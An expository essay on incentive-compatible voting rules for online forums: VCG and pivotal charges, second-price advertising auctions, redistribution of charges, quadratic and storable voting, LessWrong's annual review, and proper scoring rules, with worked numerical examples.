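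The site doesn't have to forecast the number of views, because it can bill the reader for each view as it happens. Varian and Harris (2014) show how to bill advertisers click by click in the same way in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*. With Y on top, the other readers lose 3 − 2 = 1 for each view of the top slot, because they would rather have seen X there. They gain 1 for each view of the second slot, because X is there instead of Y. The site therefore adds 1 to the reader's bill for every view of the top slot and subtracts 1 for every view of the second. After 100 views of the top slot and 40 of the second, the bill is 100 − 40 = 60. This assumes that a slot gets the same number of views whichever post is in it, which is doubtful on a site where a striking title draws clicks from any position.

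### Why paying the next bid is not truthful

Search engines faced a similar problem when they began selling ranked advertising slots. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, by Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, traces how the pricing developed. In 1997 the company later known as Overture began ranking advertisers by their bids and charging each one its own bid for every click. Advertisers, some using software, kept raising their bids by a cent to overtake one another. In 2002 Google introduced the *generalised second-price auction*, in which each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below.

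The generalized second-price auction is the same as Vickrey's rule when there is one slot, but with several slots, bidding honestly is no longer the best strategy. Edelman and colleagues consider two slots that get 200 and 199 clicks an hour, and three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If all three bid honestly, the $10 advertiser gets the top slot at $4 a click and makes (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour. If that advertiser bids $3 instead, it gets the second slot at $2 a click and makes (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592.

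The advertiser can't change the price of either slot, so a bid can change the payment only by changing which slot the advertiser gets. That meets one part of Nisan's condition, but the condition also requires the rule to give each participant the result they like best at the prices they face. The top slot costs $800 and the second costs $398 for almost as many clicks, so the advertiser would prefer the second slot, but an honest bid wins the top one.

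Next-bid pricing charges the higher price on all 200 clicks, although the top slot delivers only one more click than the second. Under VCG, the advertiser would pay $398 for pushing the $2 advertiser off the page and $4 for the one click the $4 advertiser loses, a total of $402. Bidding honestly would then earn a profit of $1,598, slightly more than the $1,592 from bidding $3. A forum that charged readers the next bid for each slot would similarly encourage them to understate their valuations whenever two neighbouring slots get about the same number of views.

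Search advertisers can partly make up for this flaw because they can revise their bids at any time. Edelman and colleagues show that next-bid pricing has an equilibrium in which every advertiser gets the same slot and pays the same amount as they would under VCG with honest bids. Forum readers usually vote once and move on, so they are less likely to reach such an equilibrium.

*GSP — The Cinderella of Mechanism Design* (Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh, 2017) offers another defence of next-bid pricing. It argues that advertisers try to maximise value rather than profit, and that next-bid pricing is truthful for such bidders. A site therefore has to know whether its voters mind paying. VCG assumes that they care how much value they have left after payment, which isn't true of voters who would spend up to a slot's full worth to get a slightly better position.

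### What happens to the money

In the pinning vote, Ana and Ben pay 5 points in total, but pinning the post is worth only 2 points to the group. If the site destroys the 5 points, the three users end up 3 points worse off than if they had never voted, even though the rule picked the better result.

Charges matter much less in large groups, where one person rarely changes the result. Tideman and Tullock estimate the charges for votes on how much of a public good to buy, such as votes on a government budget. A typical voter's charge is a small fraction of their share of the cost, and all the charges together roughly equal one voter's share. They estimate that the charges would have totalled about $2,000 if all US citizens had voted on the federal budget in 1976.

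The method has done worse in small groups. Tideman tried it in fraternity houses, where it changed about 10 percent of the decisions compared with plain voting. *Clarke-Groves-Tideman-Tullock "perfect" scheme for voting-with-money* reports that the changed decisions raised the members' reported benefit by about 2.25 percent, but the charges came to 3.04 percent.

The site could share the money among the voters, but this would give them a new reason to lie. Suppose it splits the 5 points equally among Ana, Ben and Cal, so Cal gets 1.67. If Cal reports −8.9 instead of −7, the total is still just above zero and the site still pins the post. But Ana now owes 4.9 and Ben 3.9, so Cal's share rises to 2.93, a gain of 1.27 at their expense.

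Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if voters may hold any valuations, no rule can simultaneously make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the result with the highest total value, and have payments that add up to zero.

Tideman and Tullock would give up the last and waste the money, arguing that the amount is less than the cost of running the vote. They also suggest that two communities could swap what they collect, so that nobody's vote affects the money they receive. Two forums of similar size could do this easily. If neither option is available, they think splitting the money equally does little harm once there are more than about 100 voters.

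### Partial refunds

A site can safely refund some of the money if each person's refund depends only on other people's reports. In Cavallo's *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, the site holds everyone else's reports fixed and finds the smallest total it could have collected over all the reports that participant could have made. It then refunds that participant 1/n of this amount, where n is the number of participants.

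In Cavallo's example, four people value a single item at 10, 8, 5 and 4, and the winner pays 8. Each person then gets back a quarter of the second-highest value among the other three. That value is 5 for the top two bidders and 8 for the other two, so the refunds are 1.25 and 2 each. They add up to 6.5, or 81 percent of the payment. With n people, the amount left over is 2/n times the gap between the second- and third-highest values, so it shrinks as more people take part. An earlier proposal by Martin Bailey in 1997 refunded money on a similar principle, but it balanced only on average and could pay out more than it collected.

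Refunds don't help with the pinning vote. Cal's refund depends on the smallest total the site could have collected across all the reports Cal might have made. If Cal had also voted for the post, nobody would have changed the result, so nobody would have paid. That smallest total is therefore zero, and Cal gets no refund. The same is true for Ana and Ben. Cavallo proves that when valuations are unrestricted, any refund either risks a deficit or leaves some people worse off for taking part. Refunds work for a single item because each person cares only about getting it themselves, so their interests always conflict and there is something to charge for.

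Recent work does better by allowing some people to end up worse off. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) studies groups deciding whether to build something at a fixed cost, when each member's valuation lies between zero and the full cost. Each person's payment is based on an estimate of the group's total valuation that leaves out their own report. The design then estimates the error in that estimate, the error in the correction, and so on. It never runs a deficit, and the share of the possible benefit that the group keeps approaches 100 percent as the group grows, even in the worst case.

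That answers a question open since 2012, but the guarantee is weak for a forum of ordinary size. The bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/log log n, and log log n rises only from about 1.9 for a thousand people to 2.6 for a million. The best earlier guarantee covering all valuations in that range approached one half.

A site can also keep all the money in the group by ignoring one person's vote. Nath and Sandholm (2019), in *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*, call this person a "sink". The others vote and pay pivotal charges, and the sink receives the money. They prove that, with three or more options, a rule must have at least one sink if it gives nobody a reason to lie, keeps all the money in the group, uses no randomness and is impartial between the options. The worst-case loss per person from ignoring the sink's views shrinks in proportion to 1/n,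 where n is the number of people in the group.

In the pinning vote, the site could draw the sink at random. If it draws Cal, it pins the post and nobody pays. If it draws Ana or Ben, Cal outvotes the other and pays the sink 4 or 5 points. The site pins the post one time in three, so the group gains an average of 0.67 points instead of the possible 2. That is still better than the loss of 3 when the site counts every vote and destroys the payments.

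### Who can afford to vote

If the charges are in money, a rich reader can honestly report a large valuation for a small preference. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, argue that this may be unjust where wealth is unequal. They also point out that the payments are large and hard to predict, so it is difficult to replace money with an artificial currency. Ana can't know before the vote whether she will owe nothing or nearly 5 points, so she needs at least 5 in her account to cover an honest report. Lalley and Weyl's solution is to give everyone the same budget of credits.

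A limit on what people can pay may also remove the dominant strategy. In a yes/no vote, a voter with a limit still has a best report. If Ana has only 3.5 points, she does best to report 3.5 whatever the others do, although the total then understates how much she cares. With more options, she may have no best report at all. Ausubel and Milgrom give the example of a bidder who values each of two licences at $1 billion but can't bid more than $1.2 billion in total. A second bidder values one licence at $800 million. If a third bidder stays out, the first should bid under $400 million for a single licence to win both. If the third bids $1.1 billion, the first should bid over $800 million for a single licence or will win nothing. The first bidder would pay $800 million either way, which they can afford, but they have to guess what the third bidder will do.

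People on the losing side also get no compensation. Cal loses 7 points and receives nothing from Ana or Ben. If the site compensated losers for the losses they reported, they would exaggerate them. Tideman and Tullock raise the case of a town that votes to replace someone's house with a park. They answer that majority rule allows the same thing, and that a community should limit what it puts to a vote, for example by accepting such a proposal only if it includes reasonable compensation. A forum could likewise refuse to hold votes on removing a particular member's posts.

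### Practical objections and replies

The operations researcher Michael Rothkopf (2007) gave 13 objections to VCG in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* and saw little point in asking which mattered most. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever run the general version in real commerce. Varian and Harris report that Facebook has since used VCG to sell advertising. Google considered it in 2002 but shelved it, partly because it was hard to explain and advertisers would have had to learn to bid higher. In late 2012 Google adopted something close to it for advertisements matched to the text of a web page. Varian and Harris work for Google, but their account shows that VCG can run at very large scale when each participant reports a single number.

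That also answers the objection about complexity. In a general auction of n items, a bidder may need to value all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of them. Ten posts can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, but a reader supplies only ten numbers, one value per view for each post. The site sorts the posts by total value to find the best order, then sorts them again without a reader's values to work out that reader's charge.

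Ausubel and Milgrom mainly object that VCG can raise very little money. In one of their examples, the seller gets nothing for two licences although each of three bidders is willing to pay $2 billion. This is a serious drawback for a government selling licences, but a forum holding a vote has no reason to want high charges. A forum that kept the money could raise more by inventing votes. A false vote of −1.9 in the pinning example would leave the result unchanged and raise the total charges from 5 to 8.8, so destroying the money or giving it to outsiders also removes the forum's incentive to invent votes. Ausubel and Milgrom also use the licence example to show that groups of losing bidders, or one bidder using several names, can win without paying, which is a more serious worry for voting.

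Bidders may also dislike revealing their true valuations. Rothkopf imagines a builder who wins a contract with an honest bid of $100 million when the next bid is $150 million. Banks and unions then know that the builder has an extra $50 million, and bargain for some of it. Ausubel and Milgrom reply that encryption can let people check a result without seeing the bids, and that many people already give their maximum bids to online auction sites. A forum only needs to keep individual reports secret, which is easier.

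A rule that makes honesty the best strategy in a single vote may not do so over a series of votes. Rothkopf describes a buyer who needs one ton of sand and can bid for it on Monday or Tuesday. The value of Monday's sand to the buyer depends on how much competition they expect on Tuesday. Similarly, a reader who wants a post pinned once this week has to guess whether the charge would be lower later. Voting on the whole week's pins together would avoid this, but everyone would have to decide in advance.

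Rothkopf also points out that honesty may be only one of several equilibria. Suppose Ana and Ben each value pinning a post at 1 and Cal values it at −7, but Ana and Ben both report 100. The site pins the post, and neither Ana nor Ben pays, because either report alone outweighs Cal's −7. Neither can gain by switching to an honest report, so the exaggerated reports are an equilibrium even though the group loses 5. Honesty is still a dominant strategy for both, but here it does no better than exaggerating.

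Even the small effort of voting can distort the result. Suppose Ana and Ben value pinning a post at 9 between them, and 1,000 other readers would each lose 0.01. The readers' losses add up to 10, so the site should not pin the post. But no reader has enough at stake to spend ten seconds voting. Tideman and Tullock acknowledge that their method gives people little reason to vote or to think carefully first, and note that other voting systems share the problem.

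### Voters who have not worked out what they want

The proof for pivotal charges, like Vickrey's, assumes that people know their own valuations. Suppose 1,000 readers vote on whether to pin a long guide that few of them have read. If their guesses are wrong in unrelated ways, the errors will roughly cancel. But if a misleading title makes them all expect to like the guide, their reports will add up to the wrong answer even though everyone is honest. A pivotal charge does little to prevent this, because someone who probably won't change the result gains almost nothing by reading the guide first.

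*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) proposes paying people to predict the result. In the simplest version, each voter predicts the margin of the vote and then votes, and the majority wins. The organiser pays generously for accurate predictions and doesn't buy or sell votes. Voters who expect others to react to the guide much as they do can improve their predictions by reading it. They therefore have a reason to keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated, and those errors cancel out in a large group.

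The payments also discourage voters from following the crowd. Someone who hasn't read the guide might otherwise vote the way they expect better-informed people to vote. But if they believe their own opinion is related to the margin, they give up prediction money by not finding out what that opinion is.

Camara and colleagues prove that, in a large group, their mechanisms choose the best result with high probability if the voters settle on a favourable equilibrium. In any other equilibrium, the result is no worse than choosing the option that looked better before anyone learned anything. That weaker guarantee matters because voters could all expect one another to judge by the title. They could then predict the margin without opening the guide, so nobody would have a reason to read it.

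The proof assumes that the organiser can recruit any number of voters and pay them any amount, and the simple version with majority voting requires further strong assumptions. Most forums could not pay every voter enough to make reading a long post worthwhile. A forum could more realistically pay a small random panel, which resembles the committees and citizens' assemblies that Camara and colleagues have in mind.

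## Giving voters a limited budget instead of a bill

Under quadratic voting, voters know the price of their votes in advance, whereas a pivotal charge isn't known until everyone has voted. One vote on an item costs 1 point, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Voters can buy any number of votes for or against an item, including fractions, and the side with more votes wins. Because the price is predictable, a site can also give voters an allowance of credits that have no other use. That changes what the votes measure, so it is easier to start with points that voters would rather keep.

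### Why the price rises with the square

Suppose a large number of readers vote on pinning a post, and each extra vote has the same small chance, p, of deciding the result. To a reader who values pinning at v, an extra vote is worth pv. A reader who holds x votes has paid x², and at that point further votes cost 2x each. The reader keeps buying until 2x = pv, which gives

x = pv/2.

Votes are therefore proportional to valuations. If p is 1 percent, three of the readers might vote like this:

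| Valuation of pinning | Value of one more vote | Votes bought | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| +200 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| +600 | 6 | +3 | 9 |
| −1,000 | 10 | −5 | 25 |

Two of the three voters want the post pinned, but pinning it would leave the group 200 points worse off. The votes they buy add up to −1, which is correctly against pinning.

A constant price per vote doesn't work. If every vote cost 3 points, the reader with a valuation of 200 would buy none, because a vote is worth only 2 points to them. The reader with a valuation of 600 would gain 3 points on each vote and keep buying until their purchases changed p. People with mild preferences would have no influence, and those with strong ones would try to outspend one another.

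A price that climbs too fast has the opposite fault. If x votes cost x³, a reader stops buying when 3x² = pv, so someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many votes. Lalley and Weyl (2018) point out in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic cost makes votes proportional to valuations, because only a quadratic cost has a marginal cost that rises in a straight line. Doubling every price halves everyone's votes, so they stay proportional.

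### The average pivotal charge

The average pivotal charge also grows with the square of the report, for the same reason as the expected payment in a second-price auction. If a reader reports +r and thinks the sum of the other reports is equally likely to be anywhere between −100 and +100, the expected charge is r²/400. That is 0.25 points for a report of 10 and 1 point for a report of 20.

*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) notes that the charges under an older rule, the expected-externality mechanism, approach quadratic ones as the group grows. That rule charges voters the average loss that their report can be expected to cause other people. To set the charge exactly, the designer has to know what voters believe about one another, whereas under quadratic voting the same price list works for every vote.

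Quadratic voting thus collects a small, certain payment from everyone instead of a large one from the few people who change the result. The tradeoff is that truthful voting is no longer a dominant strategy. A reader who buys a third vote spends 5 more points even if the result stays the same, so the rule fails the test in Nisan's theorem. The right number of votes depends on p, which depends on how everybody else votes.

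### What Lalley and Weyl proved

The derivation above assumes that p is the same for every voter, which isn't quite true. Lalley and Weyl worked out what happens in equilibrium when N voters choose between two options. They assume that each voter's valuation is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that each voter knows the distribution and their own valuation but not anyone else's. The possible valuations fill an interval from a negative value to a positive one, and the probability density is smooth and positive throughout, including at both ends.

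They also assume that the result doesn't flip abruptly at a tie. If X is the total of all votes, a voter with valuation v who buys x votes ends up with

vΨ(X) − x²,

where Ψ rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as X crosses a band around zero. Lalley and Weyl compare this with a close election after which the winners need some of the losers to form a government.

They measure inefficiency as

1/2 − E[SΨ(X)] / (2E|S|),

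where S is the sum of everyone's valuations and E means the expected value. This is 0 if the group always chooses the option with the higher total value, 1/2 if it tosses a coin and 1 if it always chooses wrongly. The theorem is that inefficiency approaches 0 as N grows, in every equilibrium in which voters with the same valuation buy the same number of votes.

If the average valuation is zero, all voters buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their valuations. Each person buys fewer votes as the number of voters, N, grows, in proportion to N^(−1/4), so members of a group 10,000 times as large buy a tenth as many. Lalley and Weyl conjecture that inefficiency in this case falls in proportion to 1/N.

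If the average is positive, most people's votes in equilibrium shrink in proportion to 1/N, so the winning margin settles near a fixed number however large the group becomes. If that number were 2, one opponent could overturn the result alone by buying slightly more than 2 votes for slightly more than 4 points. The margin could not stay at 2 if many opponents found this worthwhile. It also can't be so large that nobody would ever try, because the winning side would then have no reason to buy votes and the margin would shrink.

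When the band around zero is narrow, the margin settles at a level that only voters at the extreme end of the losing side would buy enough votes to reverse. The probability that a given voter is that extreme is proportional to 1/N², so the probability that a group of N voters contains one who overturns the decision is proportional to 1/N.

The theorem doesn't specify how large a group has to be, and it depends on valuations being independent. Lalley and Weyl's analysis therefore doesn't cover a forum where a news story might turn half the members against a post overnight.

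### More than two options

Eguia and colleagues extend the result to any number of options. Voters can buy votes for or against each option, again at a price proportional to the square of the number bought, and the site shares each person's payment equally among everyone else. The site draws the winner by lottery, giving an option with a vote total of V a chance proportional to e^V. For example, three options with totals of 3, 1 and 0 have chances of about 84, 11 and 4 percent.

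The proof assumes that voters' valuations are independent draws from a distribution everyone knows, that no two options have the same average valuation, and that for each option the group might include people who care about almost nothing else. Under these conditions, in every symmetric equilibrium, the probability of choosing the option with the highest total value approaches 1 as the group grows, and each person's payment approaches zero.

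The lottery gives people a reason to keep buying votes even when one option is well ahead, so the total number of votes grows without limit and no single voter can afford to overturn the result. Eguia and colleagues also show that if people can't buy votes against an option, the group can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium. For example, readers might all expect a contest between A and B and buy no votes for C, even if C is worth the most.

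Eguia and colleagues do not recommend the rule for national elections. Their proof assumes that a given payment matters equally to everyone, which is more plausible for a large association of firms than for citizens with unequal wealth. The proof also does not cover small groups, related preferences or voters who collude.

### Turnout and misjudged chances

In theory, a voter in a large election should buy only a tiny fraction of a vote. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, consider someone who would gain $10,000 from a different result and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it with each vote. The formula x = pv/2 gives 0.005 votes, which cost $0.000025. They find it hard to imagine a citizen going to a polling station to spend one four-hundredth of a cent, and think many people would round up to one vote and pay a dollar.

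That is 200 times as many votes as the theory recommends. If even a modest share of voters paid a dollar, p would fall and the people following the formula would buy still fewer votes. The result would then depend almost entirely on those who had paid the dollar, and quadratic voting would work much like one person, one vote.

Misjudging p doesn't change which side wins if everyone misjudges it by the same factor. If all the members of a forum think their votes are twice as likely to matter as they really are, they all buy twice as many. But suppose a proposal is worth 300 points in total to its supporters and would cost its opponents 400. If only the supporters overestimate p by a factor of two, they buy votes as if the proposal were worth 600 to them, and they win. Campaigns that tell only one side that the vote is close could have this effect.

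Turnout can also distort the result. Suppose people vote only if their expected gain exceeds the trouble of voting, which varies from person to person, starting near zero. After payment, a quadratic voter's expected gain is p²v²/4. Someone who cares twice as much is therefore about four times as likely to vote and buys twice as many votes, so on average they have eight times the influence when they should have twice as much. Under one person, one vote, the expected gain is pv, so someone who cares twice as much is twice as likely to vote, and the result reflects how much people care without charging them.

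Kaplow and Kominers find this calculation interesting but not very important in practice, because few people vote in large elections to change the result. Most vote out of duty or habit, or so they can say they did. A designer should therefore worry less about how many people vote than about whether one side's supporters are more willing to vote. Charging for votes could affect that willingness, since some people may resent paying to do their civic duty or be put off by the arithmetic.

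### From money to credits

Giving each voter the same number of credits removes the advantage of wealth. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used such credits in 2019 to divide $40 million among competing proposals, according to Eguia and colleagues.

Credits that are worthless outside the vote restrain voters only if the ballot has more than one question. With 100 credits and a single question, everyone spends all their credits on ten votes, and the result is an ordinary majority vote. With several questions, spending a credit on one means giving up whatever it could have achieved on the others.

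Casella and Sanchez, in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, derive the best way to divide the credits, on the assumption that every vote on every question is equally likely to matter. Let a voter have B credits and valuations v₁ to v_K for K questions. To get the most from the budget, the voter should make the value of the last credit spent on each question equal, which leads to

votes on question k = √B × v_k / √(v₁² + … + v_K²).

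A reader with 100 credits who values two posts at 3 and 4 should cast 6 and 8 votes, which cost 36 + 64 = 100. A reader who values them at 30 and 40 should cast the same votes. The votes therefore show only the ratio between a reader's values for the two posts, not how much the reader cares about either.

A limited budget can produce the wrong result. Suppose one reader values a single post at 1 and cares about nothing else on the ballot, so that reader puts ten votes on it. Another reader values each of 25 posts at 10, including this one, and spends four credits on each, which buys two votes. If they disagree about the post, the first reader outvotes the second by five to one despite caring a tenth as much.

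Casella and Sanchez point out that the problem disappears if the square root in the denominator is about the same for everyone, which is more likely on a long ballot. A designer can also decide, as a matter of fairness, that each person's overall stake should count equally, in which case the votes measure the right thing by definition. When Casella and Sanchez wrote, nobody had worked out the equilibrium for quadratic voting on several questions. They doubt that every vote would be equally likely to matter in equilibrium, though voters may not notice the differences.

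### Storable votes and linked decisions

A budget can reveal priorities without a quadratic price. In the 2000s the economist Alessandra Casella proposed *storable votes*, which let committee members save votes on questions they care little about and cast several on one that matters to them. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2003) found that people in the laboratory cast more votes when they cared more, but did not follow the exact equilibrium strategy, which is hard to calculate. The groups still did almost as well as the theory predicted for perfect players.

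In a large election, the best strategy is usually to put all spare votes on one question, so Casella and the statistician Andrew Gelman simplified the rule. Everyone gets one ordinary vote on each question and a single bonus vote to use on any one of them.

The gain is easy to calculate if valuations are independent and neither side is expected to be larger or to feel more strongly. Suppose there are four questions and a voter's strength of feeling on each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The four ordinary votes go to questions with an average value of 0.5, and the bonus vote goes to the voter's top priority, which averages 0.8. The average across all five votes is 0.56, 12 percent more than 0.5. The improvement over tossing coins is also 12 percent larger than under majority voting.

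In 2007, the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein published a stricter way of linking decisions. Suppose a committee faces 100 similar decisions, and experience suggests that a member feels strongly about 30 of them. The committee requires each member to mark exactly 30 as strong, so a member who exaggerates on a minor question has to give up a mark on an important one. Someone who feels strongly about 35 has to understate five, but as the number of decisions grows, almost everyone's true share comes close to the expected one. As Casella and Sanchez summarize the result, the group then loses nothing, in the limit, by getting members to be honest.

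The drawback is that the designer has to know how preferences are distributed and have many similar decisions to link. Storable and quadratic votes require neither, but they can be expected only to improve on majority voting.

### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested this with real preferences in May 2016 by recruiting 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants voted on four measures that campaigners were preparing for that year's state ballot. These would have allowed bilingual classes in public schools, made police check the immigration status of people they stopped for an offence, lengthened the time teachers work before getting tenure, and required a public vote on infrastructure projects over $2 billion. Participants then divided 100 points among the measures to show how important each was to them.

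About half the participants also cast a bonus vote. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting, choosing between four votes of weight 1 on different measures, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2. After removing people who had failed an attention check or given unusable answers, Casella and Sanchez kept 306 people in the first group and 313 in the second. To give the votes some consequence, they promised $250 to an organization supporting any measure that passed.

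In both groups, the new rule produced the same four results as majority voting. Casella and Sanchez then simulated 10,000 elections for each group by drawing participants at random, with replacement, along with their votes and points. They measured welfare as the total points of everyone on the winning side of each measure. In the table, a welfare score of 0 is the average from deciding by coin toss, and 100 is the best possible.

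| Simulations using participants' actual votes | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least one measure | 35% | 35% |
| Average welfare score under majority voting | 72 | 95 |
| Average welfare score under the new rule | 80 | 98 |
| Share of those minority wins elections in which total welfare fell | 28% | 36% |

Both rules did better than majority voting on average, although the differences were not statistically significant. The columns are not directly comparable, because majority voting happened to work much better in the quadratic group. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the groups and simulated several plausible ways of voting, the average scores were about 90 for majority voting, 94 for the bonus vote and 97 for quadratic voting.

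Voters made many mistakes. Only 74 percent put the bonus vote on the measure they had given the most points. In the quadratic group, 40 percent chose the single heavy vote, though in theory it was the best choice for 24 percent. The immigration measure shows how a few such mistakes can matter. In the bonus-vote group it lost by 129 votes to 125, although its supporters had given it more points in total. The bonus votes should have corrected this, but with them the measure lost by more, 181 to 170. Of the 23 people who rated immigration highest but used their bonus vote elsewhere, 16 were supporters, though with numbers this small that may be chance.

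However, mistakes did not make the rules worse than majority voting. When simulated voters placed their extra votes completely at random, average welfare was the same as under majority voting. With participants' actual choices, adding one ordinary vote per measure to the quadratic ballot cut the share of elections with a minority win from 35 to 22 percent, and the share in which welfare fell from 36 to 17 percent.

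The way the study measures welfare favours these rules in one respect. Every participant had 100 points, so someone who hardly cared about any of the four measures counted as much as someone who cared deeply about all of them. The study tests whether a budget reveals people's priorities, but it can't detect errors that arise when some people have more at stake than others.

### LessWrong's annual review

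Every year, LessWrong users nominate and review posts from an earlier year, then vote on them with a limited budget. *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (Pace, 2019) set out the original rules. Each voter gets 500 credits. The first vote on a post costs 1 credit, the second costs 2 and the nth costs n, whether the votes are for or against it. Five votes on one post, eight on another and one on a third cost 15 + 36 + 1 = 52 credits. A voter can cast at most 31 votes on a single post, which costs 496 credits.

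Buying n votes costs n(n + 1)/2 credits. A voter for whom each extra vote on a post is worth 8.6 credits buys eight, because the ninth would cost 9. Votes are therefore proportional to valuations, rounded down. Not every rising price would work as well, though Pace thought, without being sure, that any would. If the nth vote cost n² credits, the same voter would buy only two, and a voter who cared four times as much would buy five.

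The vote was to decide which posts went into a book. One commenter objected that once a post is sure of a place, more votes for it are wasted, so voters would understate their support for obvious winners, such as the series *Embedded Agency*. A post from that series came first, so any understatement did not keep it out.

A more serious problem is that voters can save credits by subtracting 1 from every vote on a ballot, which doesn't change the ranking because the ranking depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a voter gives 4 votes to each of 30 posts and none to the other 45, which uses 300 credits. Giving 3 to each of the 30 and −1 to each of the 45 has the same effect but uses 225. For someone who gives 10 votes to each of five posts and none to the other 70, however, the same change raises the total from 275 credits to 295.

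A user later described how to apply this to whole categories. A voter who wants posts on other subjects to rank above posts about AI can give +1 to 250 non-AI posts and −1 to 250 AI posts. This uses all 500 credits and creates a 2-point gap between the categories. With upvotes alone, the same gap would take 750 credits. The voter may not think any of the downvoted posts is bad. The user proposed ranking the two categories separately, which would remove the incentive because moving a whole category up or down doesn't change the order within it.

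The published results suggest that few voters do this. *2018 Review* (Pace, 2020) reports that 59 of 430 eligible users voted on 75 posts in the first review. A commenter calculated that about 71 percent of the votes were neutral and that positive votes outnumbered negative ones 4.8 to 1. Voters trying to stretch their credits would have cast far more negative votes. One voter admitted to subtracting 2 from every vote but doubted that anyone else had.

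With so few voters, one person could still have a large effect. The median post received 17 votes, and a change of 10 to 15 points was enough to move a post about ten places. One person spent 465 credits to give a post −30. Under quadratic pricing, each additional point took more credits than the last, but the voter had little else to do with them. The software also undercharged for negative votes, and another user managed to spend 10,000 credits, so the organizers corrected 18 ballots and discarded one.

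For the review of 2020, the site replaced the numbers with seven buttons and hid the credits. Raemon (2022), in *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?*, reported that 175 people had voted so far, with few downvotes, and that most had spent much less than 500 credits. Only 73 had cast five or more votes. The strongest button was worth 9 votes and cost 45 credits, so the other 102 people could have spent at most 180 credits each.

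A budget that people don't use up cannot discourage exaggeration. Those 102 voters could have pressed the strongest button every time without giving anything up, just as a forum reader can always cast a strong vote. Raemon still felt that the votes reflected how good people thought each post was. If so, the voters had some reason other than the budget to be honest. Raemon also suggested a single negative button, worth −4 and requiring 10 credits, to stop people from lifting their favourites with −1 votes that use few credits.

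Participation has since grown, but many people still cast only a few votes. In the review of 2023 posts, 161 of 408 voters cast the six votes that the organizers had asked for (Raemon, 2025, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*). A year later, 135 of 363 did (RobertM, 2026, *Voting results for the 2024 review*).

In both years the site also multiplied each person's votes by the strength of their strong vote, which depends on karma. Most long-standing users had a multiplier of 8 or 9, and a few had 14. The multiplier doesn't change how a voter should divide the credits, but it gives users with the same budget unequal influence. A user with a multiplier of 14 can add 14 points to a post with 1 credit, while a user with a multiplier of 7 needs 3 credits to do the same.

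## Scoring votes against a later verdict

If moderators will later judge a post, a site can ask users how likely the moderators are to approve it, and then penalize them according to the verdict. Unlike a charge or a budget, this penalty depends on whether the voter turns out to be right. The formula for the penalty determines whether users have a reason to state the probability they believe.

If the penalty is the distance between a user's report and the moderator's verdict, users can gain by exaggerating. Squaring the distance prevents this. Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a moderator will approve a post, where approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Without squaring, the penalty for a report of 0.6 is 0.4 after approval and 0.6 after rejection, or 0.48 on average. The penalty for a report of 1 is 0 after approval and 1 after rejection, or 0.40 on average, so the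 user does better by exaggerating. With squaring, the average penalty is 0.24 for a report of 0.6 and 0.40 for a report of 1, so the user does better by reporting 0.6.

| Report | Average penalty, plain distance | Average penalty, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that the best report under the plain distance is always 0 or 1, so the report shows only which verdict the user thinks more likely. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives users the best expected score when they report their true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

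### Deriving the quadratic and logarithmic rules

Let A(r) be the penalty for a report of r after approval, and B(r) the penalty after rejection. A user who believes the probability is p expects to pay pA(r) + (1 − p)B(r). For honesty to be best, this must stop falling and start rising at r = p, so its slope there must be zero:

pA′(p) + (1 − p)B′(p) = 0, for every p.

The plain distance has slopes of −1 and 1, so the left side is 1 − 2p, which is zero only for a user who thinks approval and rejection are equally likely. The quadratic or Brier rule has penalties of (1 − r)² after approval and r² after rejection. Their slopes are −2(1 − r) and 2r, which cancel for every p when r = p. The logarithmic rule has penalties of −ln r after approval and −ln(1 − r) after rejection, and their slopes, −1/r and 1/(1 − r), also cancel.

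Under the quadratic rule, a false report adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty. The logarithmic rule punishes false certainty much more heavily. If a user reports 0.99 before a rejection, the penalty is 0.98 under the quadratic rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. If the user reports 1, the penalty is 1 under the quadratic rule and infinite under the logarithmic rule. A site that keeps point balances will usually prefer the quadratic rule because it caps the loss on each vote.

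John McCarthy and Leonard Savage worked out the general form of these rules, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version. Take any convex curve G(p), meaning one that never bends downwards, and treat scores as rewards. When a user reports r, draw the tangent to the curve at r. The user's score is the tangent's height at 1 if the moderator approves, and its height at 0 if not:

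S(r, approved) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, rejected) = G(r) − rG′(r)

A user with belief p expects a score equal to the tangent's height at p. Since a convex curve never lies below its tangents, the user can expect at most G(p), and an honest report achieves it. Apart from technical exceptions, every proper rule has this form. The curve −p(1 − p) gives the quadratic rule, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the logarithmic one.

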